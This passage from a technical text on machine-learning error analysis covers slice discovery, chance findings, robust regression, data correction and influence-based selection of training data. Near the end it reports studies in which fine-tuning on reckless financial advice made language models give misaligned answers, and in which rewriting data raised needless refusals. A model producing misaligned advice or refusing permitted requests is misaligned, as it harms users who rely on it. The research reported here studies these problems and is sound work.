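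## From flagged points to weak spots in the model

A list of misclassified or influential observations is of limited use until someone can describe what they have in common. A good description specifies a group, such as new customers who already have a loan, and gives the model's error rates inside and outside it. Researchers call such a group a slice.

### Trees that predict errors or influence

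The simplest way to find a slice is to train a second model to predict where the first one fails. The second model is a small decision tree, fitted to the test observations, that uses their features to predict whether the first model got each one right. Each branch ends in a group defined by two or three conditions.

Suppose a lender's model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 test borrowers. The tree first separates borrowers who already have another loan, then splits that group by how long they have been customers.

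| Group | Borrowers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other loan | 800 | 56 | 7% |
| Other loan, customer for over a year | 140 | 14 | 10% |
| Other loan, newer customer | 60 | 30 | 50% |

The last group contains 6% of the borrowers and 30% of the errors. The tree predicts individual errors poorly, since even in its worst group it is right only half the time, but that doesn't matter here. *FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) ignores its trees' accuracy and only searches their branches for groups with a high share of errors.

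The same method works for influence. *Influential Instances* uses a model that predicts a penguin's sex from its body measurements. It retrains the model 222 times, leaving out one penguin each time, and records how much the predicted probability of "female" changes on average. Removing the most influential penguin changed it by 1.2 percentage points. A table of the top ten penguins would mean little to most readers, so the paper fits a tree with two levels of questions to predict influence from the measurements. Penguins with deep bills were the most influential. A second tree, fitted to influence on the prediction for one particular penguin, picked out heavy penguins with deep bills.

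These trees show where the influential observations are, but not why they are influential. Deep-billed penguins might be rare, hard to classify or badly measured, and someone would have to inspect them to find out. The chapter calls the model a random forest in one place and a support vector machine in another. If it was a random forest, some of the 1.2 points could come from ordinary variation between fits.

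### Searching ranges of features

A single decision tree splits the data in only one way, so it can miss a weak group that its first split divides. Search methods try many groups instead. Ackerman and colleagues' program fits a separate tree to every combination of up to three features. For a numerical feature, it also finds the shortest range that holds most of the data and trims it a little at a time. If accuracy falls after a trim, the narrower range is a weak spot, and if accuracy rises, the program checks the trimmed pieces.

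They applied the program to a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the test data | 14,653 | 85.2% |
| Aged 33 to 64 | 8,538 | 79.7% |
| Aged 33 to 64, working 41 to 99 hours a week | 3,019 | 74.9% |
| Working 40 to 43 hours, in one class of employment | 141 | 67.3% |

The figures imply an accuracy of about 93% for people outside the 33 to 64 range. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that this gap probably violates a requirement to serve all ages equally well. But few very young people earn over $50,000, so a model that always predicts the lower income category would be right about nearly all of them. The gap may mostly exist because income is harder to predict in middle age.

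Measuring how well the model ranks people within a group can reduce this problem. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches for groups where a random person from the positive class is unusually unlikely to get a higher score than a random person from the negative class. A model can't do well on this measure by always predicting the lower class.

Many search programs need numerical features cut into bins, and they can easily miss a weak group that straddles two bins. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids bins by using a running sum. Suppose a program grades eight essays, and its errors (predicted grade minus recorded grade), from the youngest writer to the oldest, are −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The average error is zero, but the running sum goes −1, −2, −2, −3, −2, −2, −1, 0. It is furthest from zero after the fourth essay, so the method would split the writers there. In these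 essays, the program tends to grade younger writers too low and older ones too high. Dividing the largest distance from zero, 3, by the errors' standard deviation and by √8 gives about 1.2. This is just under the 5% cutoff of 1.36, so eight essays are too few to establish the pattern.

A second running sum, of squared errors, finds groups whose grades are erratic but not too high or too low on average. Separating the two problems helps with diagnosis, because shifting the grades by a constant could remove a consistent bias but would not fix erratic grades.

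### Slice discovery in images and text

Photographs and news stories have no columns for age or income, so slice discovery methods group them by learned features. *Domino* (2022) defines the goal as finding groups that an expert would recognise as a single concept and on which the model being examined does worse than on the rest of the data by a chosen margin. It uses CLIP, a separate model that represents images and captions in the same vector space, to group images with similar content and similar errors, then retrieves a phrase that matches each group. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that such a phrase may be wrong about why the errors occurred, because it comes from a model unconnected with the one being examined.

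Like the search for label errors, slice discovery needs held-out data, as *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) points out.

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test observations by the training data that influenced them. The aim is for the errors in each group to be "wrong for the same reason". Their method, InfEmbed, works as follows:

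1. Approximate the inverse Hessian using only 100 directions, as H⁻¹ ≈ MΛ⁻¹Mᵀ. The columns of M are the directions, and Λ holds the curvature along each.
2. Turn the gradient g of each test observation's loss into 100 numbers, μ = Λ^(−1/2)Mᵀg.
3. Cluster these lists of numbers with k-means, which assigns each observation to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats.
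4. Calculate the model's accuracy in each cluster and keep the clusters where it is low.
5. Add up μ over a weak cluster, and find the training observations whose own μ has the most negative dot product with the total.

The dot product of a training observation's μ and a test observation's μ is the estimated influence of the training observation on the test observation. Two test observations with similar μ therefore have similar influence scores across the training set. Step 5 finds the training observations that most raised the cluster's loss. Wang and colleagues call these observations opponents.

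Choosing K is awkward, so a variant lets the user define what counts as a problem, such as at least 25 observations with an accuracy of at most 40%. It splits the data into three clusters, then keeps splitting each cluster until it meets the rule or becomes too small.

If similarity is computed from the last layer's gradients alone, it equals the dot product of the two observations' features times the dot product of their errors, where an error is the label minus the predicted probabilities. For two cats that the model calls dogs with a probability of 0.9, both errors are (0.9, −0.9) and their dot product is 1.62. For one of these cats and a dog that the model calls a cat with the same probability, the dot product of the errors is −1.62. Clustering therefore tends to separate mistakes in opposite directions, even when the pictures look alike.

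Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on models with planted faults. The table shows what share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members belonged to the planted group, with Domino's result in brackets.

| Planted fault | Photographs | Medical images | Medical time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.57 (0.39) | 0.64 (0.60) |
| Misleading correlation | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.55) |
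| Wrong labels | 0.67 (0.60) | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.81 (0.90) |

On a second benchmark, which used artificial images, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, the best earlier method. But InfEmbed also had a higher false discovery rate, 15% compared with 7%.

They then tried the method on a model that sorts news stories into four topics and had misclassified 475 of 7,600 stories. Nine clusters contained 438 of these errors. In one cluster, the model had labelled all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. The method clusters partly by error, so it tends to separate the mistakes from similar stories that the model got right. An accuracy of 0% in a cluster therefore doesn't show that the model fails on all similar stories. To find out whether country names cause the errors, someone would have to measure the error rate on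 all the business stories that mention a country.

### What different patterns suggest

Training data can help explain why a model does badly on a slice. Ackerman and colleagues suggest running the model on training observations from the same slice. If it does badly there too and the slice is small, more data may help. If it does badly on a large slice, the model may need different logic for those inputs. The table extends this idea to four common causes.

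| Likely cause | Typical pattern | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Few similar training observations, and retrained models disagree | Add some examples and see whether errors fall |
| Shortcut feature | Errors depend on something irrelevant to the class, such as a hospital's tag | Add or remove that feature in test inputs |
| Conflicting labels | Similar training observations have different labels | Have people relabel a sample without seeing the labels |
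| Missing variable | Plenty of similar observations, and retrained models make the same errors | Look outside the data for what the errors share |

Gus, the borrower who had just lost his job, is an example of the last kind. No search over income and debts could have isolated borrowers like him.

Wang and colleagues give a controlled example of a shortcut. They took x-rays used to sort children into five age groups and added a tag to every training image from the mid-puberty group, but to none of the test images. The trained model did badly on mid-puberty test cases, and InfEmbed's worst slice consisted mainly of them. About 80% of the slice's opponents were tagged training images. Results were similar with a stripe or a blur instead of the tag.

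Since every mid-puberty training image had the tag, the opponents would also be consistent with some other problem with that age group. A person still has to notice the tag and test its effect, for example by adding it to x-rays from other age groups and checking whether the model then predicts mid-puberty.

Wang and colleagues also found what looks like a natural shortcut in a network trained on ImageNet. In one slice, the network labelled photographs of wedding gowns as "groom", and the opponents were pictures labelled "groom" that showed a groom and a gown together. The network had apparently learned to associate gowns with the label "groom". For convenience, Wang and colleagues looked for opponents among the evaluation images, which were not used in training, so the opponents illustrate the suspected cause of the errors but cannot have taught the network to make them. They also illustrate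 conflicting labels, because each shows two objects but has a label for only one.

Correlated features can also mislead the diagnosis. In one of Debelak's simulations, a grading program penalised essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The running-sum method detected a problem in every trial but identified the right feature in only 66% of them.

### How many bad groups chance produces

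The error rate measured on a small slice is only a rough estimate. Ackerman and colleagues describe a credit model that misclassified 70 of 300 test applicants, or 23%. Among the 21 applicants with one type of credit history, it misclassified 7, or 33%. A 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 17% to 55%, so the group may be no worse than average. They calculate a 19% chance that 21 applicants picked at random would include at least 7 errors. With twice as many applicants and the same error rate, the chance would be about 4%.

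Searching many groups raises the chance of a false alarm. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) notes that eight tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one, and a search may cover thousands of groups.

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% in each of 200 separate groups, and the test data contain 50 people from each. About five groups will have an observed error rate of 20% or more, and there is a roughly even chance that at least one group will have 12 or more errors. A group with exactly 12 errors has an observed error rate of 24% and a confidence interval of about 14% to 37%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. The usual interval is valid for a group chosen in advance, not for one chosen because it was the worst of 200. In another 50 people from that group, the expected number of errors is 5.

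Real searches produce many such groups. When Siegl and colleagues ran a basic search on the census data, the five worst groups averaged 27 people, close to the minimum allowed size of 20. None passed a significance test on separate data, so they were probably flukes. After they made the search favour larger groups with a better balance of classes, 77 of the top 100 passed. But the top five then averaged about 6,500 people, over half the data searched, and the model ranked people only slightly less accurately within them than elsewhere, so these groups hardly count as weak spots.

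A search program's results also depend on its settings. Debelak tested SliceLine, a widely used search program, on simulated data. With its default threshold, SliceLine found nothing, even where there was a real difference. With a more sensitive threshold, it raised a false alarm in 94% of data sets that had 100 observations and no real difference, compared with 2% for the running-sum method.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) combines two safeguards against chance findings. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares error rates with and without each property on half of the data. The first safeguard is to repeat the comparison after shuffling the yes-or-no values among the questions, so that any remaining difference must be due to chance, and to keep only the properties whose original differences stand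 out from the shuffled ones. The second is to require each of these properties to show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on the other half of the data.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about long documents. Its error rate was 36 points lower when the documents were dense with names, but the difference was only 5 points on the held-out half.

The method did confirm patterns in a test built to contain one. The model had to find a code by looking it up through linked tables. It failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the rest. The method reported six patterns, but five were versions of this one. Counting reported slices can therefore exaggerate the number of separate faults. Ackerman and colleagues' trees produced 1,640 slices for a model of frog calls that made only about 71 errors.

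Failure to confirm a pattern is weak evidence that it is absent. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 10-point difference less than 4% of the time. They confirmed a difference four times out of five only when it reached about 36 to 47 points. Their shuffling also let through more false patterns than a standard correction for multiple tests, so it has no clear advantage. The held-out check reduced false reports for both methods.

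The lender with 60 suspicious borrowers should therefore write down how the slice is defined, collect new cases that fit the definition and count the errors again. If the model misclassifies 24 of 60 new borrowers from the slice, the error rate is 40%, with an interval of about 29% to 53%. That is still far above the rates of 7% and 10% in the other groups. The lender should report the 40% rather than the original 50%, which was probably inflated because the slice was chosen for its errors. To learn whether the weakness comes from the data or from one training run, the lender can retrain the model from several random starting points and measure the error rate in the same slice each time.

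### Can people interpret the slices?

A cluster of images is useful only if someone describes it correctly. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, asked 15 computing students to look at groups of 20 photographs and describe where an object detector was failing. The researchers then found new photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

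| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than showing random errors. Even with its slices, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

A description that fitted most of the photographs was no more likely to be correct. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 giraffes standing behind trees, and also misses 20% of giraffes in general. A slice made up of those 20 misses would look consistent, and everyone might describe it as "giraffes behind trees". The detector is no worse on such giraffes than on others, but the slice doesn't show this because it leaves out the 80 that the detector found.

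People also often described the same photographs differently. The three participants who viewed each slice all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest tools that let users test a description immediately and that look for counterexamples. *Divisi* (2025) offers something similar for tabular data by letting users switch a condition in a rule on or off and see the error rate change. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person says whether selected texts belong to a slice, and a classifier learns from the answers. This method needed as few as 2% of the labels on a task of recognising toxic comments.

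### Language models that name weaknesses

Researchers now use language models to write the descriptions. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label each test question with the skill it requires, clusters similar skills into a tree, and then uses the model to summarise each branch. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% on using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships.

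The method starts at the top of the tree and tests whether accuracy in each branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in all its sufficiently large sub-branches. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic within it, the method moves down to the sub-branches where the model does badly. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches tested, so some of the reported weaknesses could be due to chance.

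Other projects apply the idea more widely. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026) sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 data sets into a single list of error types. *GH-ESD* (2025) has a language model propose reasons why an object detector fails, then uses a model that handles both images and text to look for each reason in the relevant part of the picture. *ProbeLLM* (2026) generates new questions to expose failures and clusters the results. It found more clusters for models with higher error rates (a correlation of 0.86). The paper takes this as a sign that weaker models fail in more varied ways, but the number of clusters may also rise simply because there are more errors to cluster.

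A description of a model's errors is only a hypothesis, however fluent it is. If a language model read the errors before proposing an explanation, an analyst cannot use the same errors to confirm it. Repantis and colleagues therefore require any errors used to suggest a property to come from outside both halves of their data. Under this rule, the analyst needs three separate sets of test cases: one to suggest explanations, one to choose among them and one to confirm the choice.

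## Correcting the data and checking the result

After identifying the observations that contribute to a model's errors, an analyst decides what to do with each one. The decision depends on whether its label is right, how confident the model is, how far the observation is from the other data, and how much it influences the model.

| Label | Confidence | Distance from other data | Influence | Action |
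|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the right one is known | Any | Any | Any | Correct the label, starting with the most influential cases |
| Right | High | Near | Low | Keep |
| Right | Any | Far | High | Keep, and collect similar cases |
| Right, but similar cases have different outcomes | Low | Near | Low | Keep, and have the model abstain on new cases like it |
| Doubtful, and nobody can check it | Any | Any | High | Reduce the weight |
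| Right, but the recorded value is extreme | Large residual | Near | High | Compare with a robust fit |
| No label fits, or the record is corrupt | Any | Any | Any | Remove |

The first column matters most, and someone usually has to look at the record to fill it in. The other three columns help decide which records to look at first.

If doubtful records get a weight of 0.5, two of them count as much as one good record. A model can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person. If a wrong decision costs a bank ten times as much as a loan officer's review, a calibrated model should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 10%. It would abstain on Ben, whose probability of repaying was 0.52, because even the better decision would have a 48% chance of being wrong.

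Three observations from earlier sections need three different actions:

- **The borrower at x = 10 whose label was changed to "defaulted".** The label is wrong, the features are far from most others, and the influence is the highest in the data. Correcting the label restores the slope from 0.08 to 0.85. Removing the borrower gives almost the same slope, but discards one of only two records far from the centre.
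- **A child in Koh and Liang's hospital data.** After the researchers deleted most of the children, the four left had by far the most influence on one child's prediction. Their labels were right. Deleting the top of that list would have left no children at all, when the model needed more of them.
- **A placeholder page in RVL-CDIP.** No category fits it, and it has so many near-identical copies that removing one would probably change little. The sensible action is to remove all the copies together, or to add a category for missing pages.

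### Why removal is the riskiest choice

Correcting an observation's label keeps its features in the data, and reducing its weight keeps some of its effect, but removing it loses both. If the removed observation was correct but rare, it may have been the only evidence about a group, as with the memorised images that helped networks classify a few similar test images.

A robot experiment shows how filtering data for quality can discard the cases that matter. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, trained a robot to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. Its policy, the model that chooses its movements, learned from human demonstrations. Two thirds of them showed the bin being slid into place, and the rest showed it being picked up and put down first. Agia then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The policy trained on the uncurated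 data always slid the bin and failed every time.

Two filters that included a measure of demonstration quality gave the pick-and-place demonstrations low scores because the movements in them varied more. Policies trained on the filtered data still slid the bin. A third method, CUPID, scored each demonstration by its estimated influence on success and failure in 25 trial runs. It kept more of the pick-and-place demonstrations, and the resulting policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

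Removing observations can also bias a result when all of them are sound. For example, an analyst might fit a straight line to a large data set that follows one with normally distributed errors, delete every observation more than two standard deviations from the line, and repeat until none lies that far away. The first round removes about 5% of the data. Each round lowers the estimated standard deviation, which puts more observations beyond the cutoff. By the end, the analyst has deleted about 15% of the data, and the estimated standard deviation is 27% too low. The reported standard errors are about a fifth smaller than in the original fit, although the estimates are less precise.

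The fit looks better after every round of deletions, so a better fit can't justify them. The analyst needs a reason that would hold however the deletions changed the result, such as a broken sensor or a duplicated form.

### Robust losses

A robust loss limits the effect of large residuals without anyone having to choose which observations to delete. The Huber loss is squared for small residuals and grows in a straight line for large ones:

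loss = u²/2 if |u| ≤ k, and k|u| − k²/2 otherwise

Here u is the residual divided by a robust estimate of the typical error. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the conventional threshold, k = 1.345, which keeps about 95% of the efficiency of least squares when the errors are normal. Repeated weighted least squares can find the fit, with a weight of 1 for residuals within the threshold and k/|u| for larger ones.

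For the ten incomes, the threshold is about 13. The Huber estimate is 34.2, compared with a mean of 70 and a median of 33. The person with an income of 405 is still in the data, with a weight of 0.035.

This protection fails against high-leverage observations. An observation's pull on the coefficients is its residual times its features, and *Two-Stage Robust Sparse Gradient Methods for Regression Under Heavy-Tailed Designs* (2026) points out that the Huber loss limits only the residual. An observation with extreme enough feature values can still have a large pull. It can also pull the fitted line so close to itself that its residual never reaches the threshold.

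In the five-point regression, Huber regression with the usual threshold gives the same slope as least squares, 0.40. The last point keeps its full weight because its residual is small. Only the point at x = 4 loses weight, though it lies on the line y = x with the three remaining points. Logistic regression has a similar weakness. Its residuals can never exceed 1, but the mislabelled borrower at x = 10 still flattened the slope.

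Other methods, such as least trimmed squares, do resist leverage. Least trimmed squares minimises the sum of only the smallest squared residuals. If it uses four of the five points, it gives the line y = x, which misses the last point by 5. That line is right if the last value was a typing error, but not if y really levels off. A robust fit is therefore most useful when compared with the ordinary one. If the two agree, no small group of outliers is driving the result. If they differ, the observations with low weights in the robust fit are the ones to check.

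### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Influence scores estimate what would happen if an observation had slightly more or less weight, so deleting or upweighting the top-ranked observations seems the natural way to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They wanted to change how often a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

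They ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by influence on this behaviour and took 1,600 (2.5%) from each end of the ranking, supposedly the most helpful and the most harmful. They then fine-tuned each model again after deleting a group, doubling its weight, or replacing its answers with either a stock refusal or a stock promise to comply. As a control, they made the same changes to random groups of the same size.

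Deleting and upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, some in the wrong direction. Neither reliably beat the same change to random examples, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting answers had a much larger effect. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers rewrote 1,600 answers as refusals.

| Model | No change | Random examples | Most helpful | Most harmful |
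|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The influence ranking was therefore useful for choosing where to intervene, even though the intervention it describes did little. Gradient size may partly explain this, since gradients are small for an answer the model already finds probable and large for an improbable new one.

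Despite this gain, the share of OLMo2-7B's refusals that were appropriate fell from 77% to 68% when the rewritten examples came from the harmful end. The tradeoff was larger in a similar test on refusing dangerous requests, where rewriting the most helpful examples raised the score on one set of harmful prompts from 79 to 88 but lowered the score on a test of needless refusals from 52 to 25. The choice of examples did not always matter. Rewriting answers as promises to comply lowered the harmful-prompt score to 33 for the most helpful examples and to 35 for random ones.

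Rosser and Lee found much the same for deletion in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 25,000 documents and looked at seven behaviours, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the documents with several methods, including influence functions and a language model acting as judge, then removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For every behaviour except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing random documents. Only about 0.2% of the documents used "valid" near a word like "feelings", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use the phrase less often.

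The same methods did work when the researchers knew where the behaviour came from. Training a model on reckless financial advice makes it misbehave more widely. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then removed 6,000 examples from the mixture.

| How they chose what to remove | Removed examples that were bad advice | Misaligned answers afterwards |
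|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

The influence function was barely better than chance here, and having a language model read the examples worked best. Kowal and colleagues also reduced bad behaviour by removing examples, again with narrow data sets known to cause it.

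Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the other behaviours before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out. Training on coding problems alone also produced these behaviours. Even with all the bold markers stripped from the training documents, the model used bold type as often as before, so editing the data doesn't guarantee a fix either. Luo and colleagues added examples of the behaviour they wanted, whereas stripping the markers only removed one source of the bold type. Removing flagged observations is most likely to work when they are the only source of the behaviour.

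### Choosing demonstrations for robots

Robot learning is a good test of influence-based selection, because demonstrations are expensive and vary in quality. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) introduced QoQ, which compares the gradient for each recorded step with the gradients for steps in a few good demonstrations. Each step is scored by its closest match, and these scores are averaged over the whole demonstration. The highest-scoring demonstrations go into the training set.

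In a simulation, QoQ selected training data from 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to put a can in a bin. The policy trained on its selection succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best method based on similarity. On a real robot picking up a banana, with 60 successes and 40 failures to choose from, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. Much of the selection task was to recognise failures, and the researchers set the number of attempts to keep to the true number of successes. They didn't report results for a random selection of the same size.

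*Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (Jeong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did include one, and tested the methods on the harder problem of choosing which demonstrations of other tasks would help with a new task. QoQ and DataMIL, a method based on datamodels, each did worse than random selection in three of five combinations of data and policy. Most of the differences were small compared with the variation between training runs.

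Their own method, PICKER, beat random selection in all five combinations, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. It favours demonstrations where the existing policy represents the situation much as it does on the new task and makes errors in the same direction. In one combination, a policy trained with no extra demonstrations scored 16.9%. Adding random demonstrations lowered the score to 12.6%, and adding PICKER's raised it only to 18.0%, so most of PICKER's advantage over random selection there came from avoiding harmful data.

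Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CuraEval*, ran a stricter comparison. They used 300 successful demonstrations from six people of varying skill, kept a quarter, half or three quarters of them, and trained several policies on each selection. The table gives success rates on a simulated task called Square. For CUPID, they used their own implementation.

| Share kept | CUPID | Shortest demonstrations | Random |
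|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62.8% | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 70.7% |
| 75% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |

Training on all 300 demonstrations gave 79.7%, and no selection did significantly better. At 75%, CUPID's advantage over the full data was plausibly between −1.5 and +6.1 points. CUPID took 36 hours on a graphics processor to rank the demonstrations, and keeping the shortest ones did about as well.

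CUPID's rankings also changed from run to run, with rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31 among three scoring runs. The original paper, *CUPID* (2025), likewise reports that removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse at the Square task, while about 15% of the data was enough for an easier lifting task. It lists choosing how many demonstrations to keep as an open problem, and notes that its selection method ignores how demonstrations interact.

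### Checking the change by retraining

Every correction is a prediction that the new model will be better, and retraining is how to test it:

1. Before retraining, write down the change, the measure of success and the groups it might affect.
2. Train on the original data and on the changed data, with several seeds each.
3. Make the same change to an equal number of random observations, and repeat this with several random draws.
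4. Test all the models on data that played no part in flagging.
5. Compare the errors within each affected group as well as overall.
6. Record every change, so that somebody else can repeat or reverse it.

The number of seeds determines how small an effect the check can detect. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a gain of 1 point could easily be due to chance. With 20 runs in each average, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

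Removing records at random controls for the effects of shrinking the training set. Suppose a bank removes 200 flagged loan records. The invented figures below are averages over several random seeds, measured on 10,000 new borrowers, 600 of whom belong to the slice found earlier (newer customers who already have another loan).

| Training data | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, the slice |
|---|---|---|
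| Original | 9.4% | 40% |
| 200 flagged records removed | 8.9% | 48% |
| 200 random records removed | 9.5% | 41% |

The flagged records clearly mattered, since removing random ones changed almost nothing. Removing the flagged records lowered the overall error rate but made the model worse for the slice, probably because many of them were correct and came from the few customers like those in the slice. The bank should restore the flagged records, correct any that are wrong, and collect more from similar customers.

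The test data must not have been used to flag records. If the bank chose the 200 records by their influence on the loss for certain test borrowers, a lower loss on those same borrowers partly reflects how the records were chosen. If any test labels are corrected, every model in the comparison must be scored against the corrected labels, or the comparison will be biased towards one of them.

The scoring method should also be fixed in advance. Xu and colleagues first scored each policy by its best saved checkpoint, with 50 trials per checkpoint. Under this method, keeping the shortest three quarters of the demonstrations seemed to raise success on Square from 76.7% to 86.7%. When they scored the final checkpoint with 200 trials, using the same training seeds, success fell slightly, from 80.5% to 79.5%. They also changed the evaluation seed, so they can't tell which change mattered most, but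 picking the best of many noisy scores favors checkpoints that did well by chance.

For each changed observation, the log should include its identifier, the old and new values, the reason, the person who decided, and the method and random seed used to flag it. The original file should stay unchanged. If the bank later finds that it removed correct records from newer customers, it can restore exactly those records and retrain the model.
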